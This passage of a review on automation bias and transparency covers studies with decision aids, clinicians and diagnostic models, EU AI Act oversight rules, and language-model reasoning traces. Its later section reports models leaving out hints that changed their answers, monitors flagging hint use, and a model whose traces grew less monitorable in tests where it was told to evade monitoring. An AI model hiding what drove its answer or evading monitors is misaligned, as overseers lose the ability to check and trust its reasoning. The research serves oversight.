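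A real aid such as NASA's diversion planner can calculate its confidence only from the data it has, so even a well-calibrated label will not reflect a storm missing from that data. The 2024 experiment could not show this limitation because the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong and assigned the labels to match the stated percentages.

### Letting people choose, or telling them to check

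People may read an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this by letting students choose between the simpler and the detailed display for each mission. The aid was right on 80% of missions.

In the first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then chose a display. They chose the detailed one on 39% of missions, generally those they had rated as harder. Twelve students never chose it. Some missions carried a bigger financial penalty for a mistake, but this did not affect their choice. Students accepted 88% of correct advice when the researchers assigned them the simpler display, 92% when they were assigned the detailed one, and 91% when they chose for themselves. They rejected wrong advice most often with the simpler display, but the differences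 were not significant.

The second experiment removed the preview and let 88 students switch to the detailed display at any time during a mission. They did so on 43% of missions, and 21 of them never did. Again, having the choice did not improve their ability to reject wrong advice or to tell it from right advice.

The students looked more closely when a mission seemed difficult, but a mission can be hard even when the aid has made no mistake. This rule also gave them no reason to open the detailed display when a mission looked easy but the aid had left out a hazard. Pilots in NASA's diversion study used a similar rule, exploring alternatives mainly for risky landings.

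*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct approach. Participants who trusted the aid too much or too little received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve how accurately they used the advice or increase the benefit of a more transparent display. It was better targeted than the constant word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment because it depended on the participant's trust, but a person can follow an instruction to be careful without knowing where to look.

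### Explanations without recommendations

Tim Miller proposed that people might do better with the evidence alone if a recommendation discourages them from examining it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the recommendation and the evidence separately. They gave 142 students either no extra information, the final scores for each vehicle, or the scores with their calculations. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions, and the scores and calculations sometimes contained errors, both with and without recommendations.

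Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. With recommendations, students who had extra information chose correctly on 91% of missions, more often than those who had none. Without recommendations, the extra information gave no measurable benefit, and students who had it reported a higher workload than those who did not.

After each mission, students with extra information also judged whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant and fits the idea that recommendations make people examine the evidence less closely, but one percentage point matters little in practice.

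This is some evidence against removing recommendations from an aid that is usually right, but it is not conclusive. A direct test did not show that the benefit of extra information depended on having a recommendation, and the accuracy figures combine missions where the advice was right with missions where it was wrong. The students also had at most a minute to make a decision with a definite answer, and Miller's approach is better suited to other kinds of decisions.

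### Explaining the aid in advance

Designers can also explain how an aid works before people use it, as Pharmer and colleagues did in their other ship experiment. When the aid correctly recommended turning left, against the rule about passing behind, students followed it 61% of the time, up from 48% in the earlier study. They followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, down from 85%.

Both changes are in the direction the argument for transparency predicts, although the change in the aid's method may partly explain them. The students still barely distinguished between good and bad advice, following 72% of the right recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones. Pharmer and colleagues are also inconsistent about safety, reporting an improvement when they discuss this experiment but none in their general discussion.

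The students' trust in the aid was only loosely related to how often they followed it. The correlation was 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation. A designer who knows that a display raised trust therefore knows little about whether people will follow the aid, and less about whether they will follow it at the right times.

### Nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency in full-scope nuclear simulators, which reproduce a whole control room, and reported performance benefits in their 2019 article *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. A control room crew follows many connected systems over time, and a mistake may become apparent only through its later effects on the plant. In the vehicle task, by contrast, a student in Perth makes one choice between two vehicles and learns the answer at once.

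Their work raises the question of which part of the automation a display reveals. Some automation controls a single component. For example, a controller might keep the water in a tank at a set level by opening and closing a valve. To make it transparent, a designer can show the target level, the measured level, the valve's position and whether the controller is active. These are all physical facts or settings that the operator can compare. If the valve is fully open but the level is still falling, the operator can tell that something is wrong.

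An agent coordinates such controllers, for instance by working through a start-up procedure. The operator who supervises it needs to know which step it has reached, why it is waiting and what it will do next, but much of this information exists only in the program. An operator can see that the agent has skipped a step but may need to know the plant's condition and the procedure to judge whether skipping it was right. The agent's account of its activity may also be based on a faulty reading, just as the Recommender's graph may be based on an incomplete list of hazards.

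Evidence that transparent components help operators therefore does not show that a transparent agent would help them. The vehicle experiments come closer to testing such an agent, because people see a program's reasoning about a choice. A valve display is more like the feedback that the Royal Majesty's officers lacked.

Skraaning and colleagues also distinguish two opposite meanings of transparency. Human factors researchers usually mean that an operator can see into the automation. In fields such as computer networking, a transparent system works so smoothly that people don't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues suggest "apparency" for the first meaning to avoid confusion.

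The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a system is designed to go unnoticed by the people operating it. Its MCAS software could move the aircraft's nose down automatically, and emails between its developers and the regulator show that it was meant to work out of the pilots' sight. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing many people. Invisible automation can free operators for other work, but only if it fails safely.

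### Criticism of the three-level model

Skraaning and colleagues consider Chen's model conceptually weak and ambiguous. They ask whether designers can apply it consistently and whether its predictions are correct. They found that displays supposedly built on the model differed, even when they came from the laboratory that developed it. Some displays also presented the same kind of information at more than one level. If researchers define Level 2 differently in two experiments, the experiments do not test the same idea.

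The Perth experiments have a mild version of this problem. In the 2023 study, the display moved from Level 2 to Level 3 by showing how the aid had calculated its scores. In the 2024 article, that information belongs to Level 2, and the projected effect of the hazards belongs to Level 3. The 2024 article also treats confidence separately from transparency, with an acknowledged overlap at Level 3. This inconsistency matters little for the experiments themselves, because the articles describe the displays in detail, but it matters more to a designer deciding which level to build.

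By 2020, the evidence for the model's predictions was also mixed. In the studies that Skraaning and colleagues reviewed, transparency sometimes improved performance, but performance did not always rise with each level of transparency. Effects on workload were mostly weak. Selkowitz and colleagues found some of the predicted gains in situation awareness, but those gains were small, and Guznov and colleagues found none. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to consider the model validated.

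Most of the Perth experiments came later. They used nearly the same task, so differences between displays are less of a problem, and they found more consistent benefits. But they do not confirm the model, because Chen and colleagues expected people with a transparent interface to accept wrong advice much less often, and these experiments did not find that.

### Why the pooled analyses disagree

Narrative reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues and by van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency generally helps. In a 2023 meta-analysis, which statistically combined results from many experiments, Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency made people more accurate, faster and more dependent on automation, and improved their situation awareness. Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, call the gain in accuracy large in one passage and small to medium in another. Rajabiyazdi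 and Jamieson, by contrast, could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. When effects vary greatly between experiments, the estimate of the average effect is uncertain, so an analysis may fail to establish an average improvement even if there is one.

The two teams also approach transparency differently. Sargent and colleagues included displays of raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an aid's method. Jamieson's group defines transparency as making the automation's responsibilities, goals, activities, inner workings and effects visible to the operator. A briefing before the task might therefore count only under the first approach. The choice of experiments also matters, because an average that draws heavily on vehicle tasks like those in Perth will probably make transparency look better than one with more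 experiments like Guznov's.

The choice of performance measure may matter most for anyone concerned with catching errors. Performance can mean speed, overall accuracy, accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. The table applies the rates from the 2024 experiment to 100 missions.

| In 100 missions | Simpler display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 75) | 64.5 | 68.3 |
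| Wrong advice rejected (out of 25) | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Correct decisions in total | 82.5 | 86.5 |

Overall accuracy rises by four percentage points, almost entirely because people accept the aid's correct advice more often. The rate at which they catch its mistakes barely changes. In a meta-analysis that recorded only overall accuracy, this would still count as a clear success for transparency.

As in the earlier example of an aid that recommends turns, overall accuracy can rise while people get worse at catching errors. The more reliable the aid, the less overall accuracy reflects how well people catch its errors. If the aid were right 95% of the time, the simpler display's rates would give an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.72, or 85.3%. A display that raised acceptance of right advice to 91% would give 0.95 × 0.91, or 86.5%, even if people never rejected wrong advice.

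Many researchers therefore use a measure from signal detection theory called d′, or sensitivity. It converts the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice to positions on the normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 in the 2024 experiment. This is a real improvement, because a display that merely persuaded people to agree would also have made them accept more wrong advice. But d′ can rise when people accept more right advice without rejecting more wrong advice, as happened here.

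The students were also more inclined to agree with the aid when they had the detailed display. If that inclination had stayed the same, the group's average rates imply, under the theory's usual assumptions, that they would have rejected about 77% of wrong advice instead of 73%, and accepted slightly less right advice. Agreeing more readily was reasonable in this task because most advice was right and every mistake counted equally, but it would be unwise where accepting one piece of wrong advice could lead to the loss of a ship or an aircraft.

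Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) analysed these measures separately when they pooled six of their own vehicle experiments. In this task, the detailed displays made participants more likely to accept correct advice but did not make them more likely to reject wrong advice. The displays also increased sensitivity, speed, trust and the tendency to agree with the aid, and they reduced workload. The participants were mostly students, and experienced operators might use the calculations better.

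## Clinicians and diagnostic models that are wrong for hidden reasons

The students in Perth could compare the aid's bar graph with the map and find a hazard the aid had missed, because programmers had given the aid a fixed list of factors to add up. Many models that now read X-rays and suggest diagnoses have no such list. A computer works out their method from examples, and that method may depend on something medically irrelevant.

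### Rules that nobody wrote

Someone who programs an aid decides what it takes into account. Layton and colleagues' flight planner avoided forecast turbulence because its designers had made that a rule, so they could also explain why it ignored the chance that a storm would move.

Developers build a learned model by collecting thousands of past cases labelled with the right answer. A program then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody chooses which features of an X-ray will count, so anything in the data that helps predict the label can influence the output, whether or not a doctor would consider it evidence.

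Suppose 70% of the patients over 80 in the training records had pneumonia. Low bone density is visible on an X-ray and is a sign of age, so a model that predicts pneumonia whenever the bones look thin will be right for about 70% of these patients. At a hospital where only 30% of patients over 80 have pneumonia, the same model will be wrong for about 70% of them, and its output will look the same.

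MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes models trained to detect three heart and lung conditions from chest X-rays. The models could also predict a patient's sex, race and age. Those that did this most accurately tended to have the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups of patients. This suggests that the models were using these traits as shortcuts for diagnosis, though a correlation can't prove it.

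The labels can also be wrong. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors consistently underdiagnosed heart disease in women. The model may learn to do the same, and it would still score well if its developers tested it against more records from the same doctors.

### What a heat map shows

Since developers can't print out a learned model's rules, they often add software that explains each prediction afterwards. For medical images, a common explanation is a heat map. The model first gives an X-ray a score, such as 85 out of 100 for pneumonia. The software then estimates how much each part of the image affected the score, for example by calculating how much the score would change if the pixels there were slightly different. It highlights the most influential areas in colour on the X-ray.

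A heat map shows the clinician where the model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. A red patch on the upper chest covers both rib and lung, so the model could have responded to cloudy tissue or to thin bone. The map also doesn't show why the feature raised the score. If a model combines the X-ray with laboratory results and the patient's age, a map of the X-ray leaves those out. A map that highlights an odd place can make the clinician suspicious, but one that highlights a sensible place doesn't mean the diagnosis is right.

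In one experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In another study, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust, but a survey of opinions can't show whether their decisions improved. The review found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies, about 16%.

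### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment testing whether heat maps help clinicians recognise when a model relies on the wrong features. Regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, according to The Hospitalist, but nobody had established that they did.

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model and six with one. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of the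 six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

The maps showed the bias. For example, the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted areas of low bone density for patients over 80. The table gives the clinicians' accuracy, calculated from the changes the researchers measured against the baseline.

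| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No model (baseline for both groups) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy far more than the sound one raised it. Heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points lost, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss.

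These clinicians could have caught the error from the case description, which held the evidence for the right diagnosis, or from the map, which showed that the model was focusing on bone. We can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether they ignored the map, misread it, or noticed the bone and assumed it was relevant in a way they didn't understand. A clinician who has never seen such a map may not know what it looks like when the model is working properly, and so may not notice when it looks wrong.

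The setting was artificial. Half of the predictions came from a biased model, and such predictions should be much rarer in a hospital. The clinicians also could not examine the patient or order another test.

### When people can see the whole calculation

A heat map is a partial explanation, so its failure might only mean that clinicians need a fuller one. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested models simple enough to show in full. Across four experiments, about 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula learned from past sales. One version of the formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Everyone was given the same predicted prices, but only some participants also saw the formula, including the $350,000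 it added for each bathroom.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's output most accurately, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although on average people would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

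The researchers then showed an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and set the price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

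Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a figure already in mind. People who could predict the model's price well had just written down a figure that was too high.

Two further experiments help separate these explanations. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they were introduced to the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's output, which removed that anchor, but people who saw the formula still corrected the bad prices less. Some participants also saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially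 disappeared among them.

This supports the explanation that people overlooked the unusual layout, but the message also included an instruction to take the layout into account, so it did more than reduce information overload. The participants were lay people paid a dollar or two for a task with no consequences. A radiologist would probably notice an equally unusual feature in a scan more readily than these participants noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat.

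The formula did help the researchers. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and they write that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. People with time to study a model can use its workings to predict where it will fail. The participants had the same information but also had to make an estimate, and they did not use the information to predict the model's errors.

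### Clinical experiments since 2025

If explanations don't help clinicians reject a bad prediction, a system could hide the prediction instead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions. Clinicians first treated three patients without a model. For the next six, one group saw all of the model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers could hide every wrong prediction because they knew the true diagnoses, and they hid the correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter.

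When the model was wrong about a condition, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its prediction and 50% of the time with it. Hiding the prediction recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed than when they worked alone. They had all ticked a box confirming that the message shown in its place was not a prediction that the patient was healthy. Some may still have taken it as a hint, because it appeared next to predictions for the other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it. In practice, a filter would also have to identify wrong predictions without knowing the correct answer.

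Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in words in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each, with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest saw an answer from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: one diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

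| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for its first choice |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them identify and correct the model's errors. But these radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation (last column), which gives little support for that conclusion. Part of their advantage came from better advice, since the model was right on one more case in this format. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, but it was not significant when they compared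 only cases in which all three formats were entirely right or entirely wrong. That comparison left out many cases where the advice could make the most difference. Radiologists typed their own answers, so those who saw the reasoning may also have been better at finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one.

With the list of five, most radiologists followed the model's first choice even when it was wrong. This result was more surprising, because doctors routinely use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. It suggests that designers can't rely on displaying alternatives to make people compare them. But the model was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and these were not all the same cases, so the differences between formats may partly reflect how believable each mistake was.

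*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar failure with rare blood diseases. When a language model gave a biased answer, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, so they are much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

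Doctors catch some errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used a language model called AMIE to assess patients. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, and the trial found that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified them. Assessments made with its help contained fewer errors overall. In one response, AMIE mentioned a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report did not explicitly state. A cardiologist can check such a claim by reading the report, but there is no similar way to look up whether thin bones should count as evidence of pneumonia.

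Trials with very accurate models provide less evidence about errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings of tissue samples that pathologists made with a model's help. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. Readings improved more often than they worsened, which is a good reason to use the model, but the overall result would hardly have changed if pathologists had accepted all its mistakes.

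### Which safeguards have support

Experience gives clinicians partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which made the supposed AI look credible, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a skin diagnosis study by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

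According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. This is a reason to give clinicians links to the scan or laboratory result rather than longer explanations.

Designers can also make clinicians think before they see the advice, for instance by having them record their own diagnosis first. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites work by Bucinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think reduced over-reliance but were less pleasant to use. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they received its opinion first or second. But neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone, so thinking first did not guarantee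 that doctors would correct its mistakes.

The evidence that training helps is weaker. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that in a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues, automation bias persisted among doctors trained in how AI works. It also cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors performing colonoscopies became worse at finding abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. If this loss of skill is common, experience may protect the next generation of clinicians less than it protects this one.

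### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law relies on human oversight as a safeguard against such errors. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The Act imposes extra duties for high-risk systems. A diagnostic model is classed as high-risk if EU medical-device law covers it and requires an outside body to assess it.

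The European Commission's *Article 13* requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", but the article doesn't require an explanation with every prediction.

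The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's form must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also relaxed a separate duty on staff training, so organisations must now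 take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, rather than ensure that they do.

The clinicians in Jabbour's 2023 experiment had much of what Article 14 requires. They could override the model, and half of them had a tool for interpreting its output, but the biased predictions still misled them. Awareness of automation bias would probably have helped little, since Skitka's best-trained students knew about it and still followed 43% of wrong directives.

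Article 13's requirement to describe performance for particular groups seems more promising. If the instructions stated that a model often predicts pneumonia wrongly in patients over 80, a clinician would know when to be careful without interpreting a map. St. John and colleagues wanted naval officers to have this kind of conditional trust. But the provider has to test for the weakness first, and someone has to make the manual's warning appear on the screen when the clinician sees such a patient.

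The Act also assigns the awareness duty to the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context. For example, a hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and a busy radiologist has less time to check the system's output.

Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. The clinical experiments suggest one possible standard, which is how many of a model's wrong predictions staff reject. A hospital could measure this by giving staff past cases with known diagnoses and including some wrong predictions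 of the kind the model is likely to make. A signed record that staff had read about automation bias would not show whether they could catch an error, though it would be much easier to produce.

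## Language-model assistants and agents that state their reasons

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which a heat map cannot. It can cite a web page, list its assumptions or write out a calculation, and the operator can ask for more. These reasons seem to provide the traceable rationale that earlier systems lacked, but their value for catching mistakes depends on how well they match what produced the answer and on whether anyone checks them.

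### How a model produces a reasoning trace

A language model writes by calculating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow the text so far. It adds that word and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Developers have trained many recent models to write out steps before they answer, often by rewarding correct final answers. These written steps are called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

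The written steps can help a model reach its answer. A model multiplying two long numbers can write down partial results and use them later, because everything it has written becomes part of the text it calculates from. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the trace to a scratchpad.

A language model calculates its answer from the user's question as well as from the reasoning steps it writes, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the steps. Suppose an engineer asks why a pump failed and mentions that her manager suspects the seal. The model may blame the seal because of that remark, then write a sensible argument about pressure and wear. Every sentence could be true, and the engineer would still not learn that the remark had led to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought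 Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model's calculations run in parallel, so any account of them in sentences has to condense them and leave some out.

Researchers call a trace faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. They can rarely observe that process directly, so they look for behaviour that reveals a mismatch. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), one sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Monitorability is a separate property, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines as whether an outside monitor can recover a specific fact about the model's behaviour from the trace.

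Most users don't see the full reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. Chatbots also justify their answers in the reply itself. These justifications give reasons why an answer might be right, which may not be how the model reached it. People easily confuse the two. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers.

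### Hints that changed the answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether models mention a hint that has changed their answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A and a block of data about the question that listed the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces included an acknowledgement of it 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer than those that included it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

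At these rates, an operator can conclude little from a trace that mentions no hint. Suppose a hint decides 10% of a model's answers, and the model mentions a hint only when it decided the answer. If the model mentions 25% of these deciding hints, a trace that mentions none lowers the chance that a hint decided the answer from 10% to only 7.7%. If it mentioned 90%, the chance would fall to 1.1%.

The test is limited because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer, and METR doubts that Anthropic's correction for guessing works in every case. The hints were also so simple that a model could use them without working anything out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an unmentioned hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete, not that it is false. This distinction matters to researchers interpreting a model, but it matters less to an operator if the explanation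 omits what decided the answer.

The rates also apply only to the two models tested. Young repeated the test on 12 models that their developers have released for anyone to run, and the traces acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of influential hints, depending on the model. The rate also varied by type of hint, and models acknowledged an answer suggested by someone else only 53.9% of the time. This is a concern for operators, who often mention their own suspicions when they ask a question. These percentages are rough, because Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

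Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though an answer is also much shorter than a trace and has to leave most things out. Either way, an operator who reads only the answer will miss most of what the trace shows.

### How much a reader can still recover

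METR reran Anthropic's test with harder hints. One hint was a note about a software change. To get the answer from it, the model had to count the characters in a phrase, including spaces, and add 4,002. METR reasoned that a model that needs the scratchpad to work out a hint will leave signs of that work there. It examined 21,272 traces in which the model could not have used the hint without writing out steps. Only three plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint.

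This standard was more lenient than Anthropic's, since a trace passed if it contained the main steps, even if it attributed them to a dream. By the stricter standard, models did not reliably mention the hints, even complex ones. METR had also used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have led models to mention hints more often than usual.

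METR then gave another language model the traces without the hints and asked it to judge whether each answer came from a hint. The model identified 99.3% of the answers that did and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. So a trace can be unfaithful and still contain enough evidence to show that a hint was used. But the false alarms would be a burden in ordinary use. If 1 in 100 answers came from a hint, the model would flag about 99 of 10,000 traces correctly and 376 wrongly. The model also read every line, and METR did not test whether people could do as well.

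A faithful trace can still be too difficult for its reader to judge. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a security task in which a panel of language models fell short as monitors, even with the reference answer. Experts might have done better, so the paper recommends that researchers state which kind of monitor they tested. Operators should also ask which kind was tested when they are told that a system's reasoning is "visible", since a trace that a specialist can judge may be no use to the person on duty.

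The reasoning traces of newer models will not necessarily be easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that traces from GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, are less useful for monitoring than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and other evaluations found Astra less likely to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their traces. Fortune (2026) reported that a design technique used in Astra alarmed several safety experts, who feared mainly that other companies would take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

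### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

A chatbot's justification may still help people if it contains something they can check. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people, who answered hard factual questions such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw prepared chatbot answers, which were right half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

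| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the accuracy rates for right and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the chatbot's mistakes tended to match their own.

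Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. People were somewhat less likely to open a link when there was an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

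Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were given sources but didn't open them. This difference may exist only because careful people are more likely to click. Although the sources were usually accurate, people who opened one still answered incorrectly in more than 60% of these cases.

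Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave the country's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, even though the disproof was in the same paragraph as the answer. They accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

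People seem more likely to look at evidence when it is close to the system's answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the evidence was two short passages that opened on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. These participants also had more reason to look, because they were asked to decide whether to accept a verdict. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites other research in which people used evidence more when it was built into the page.

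A citation can also point to a step in the system's own analysis. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested answers about data in which each claim linked to the analysis behind it and the result. With these links, people judged correct claims more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate than they did with no explanation. Showing the program code protected people from incorrect claims less well than the links did. Code contains the whole method, but a reader has to work out which line produced a given number.

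### Reasoning traces that readers cannot check

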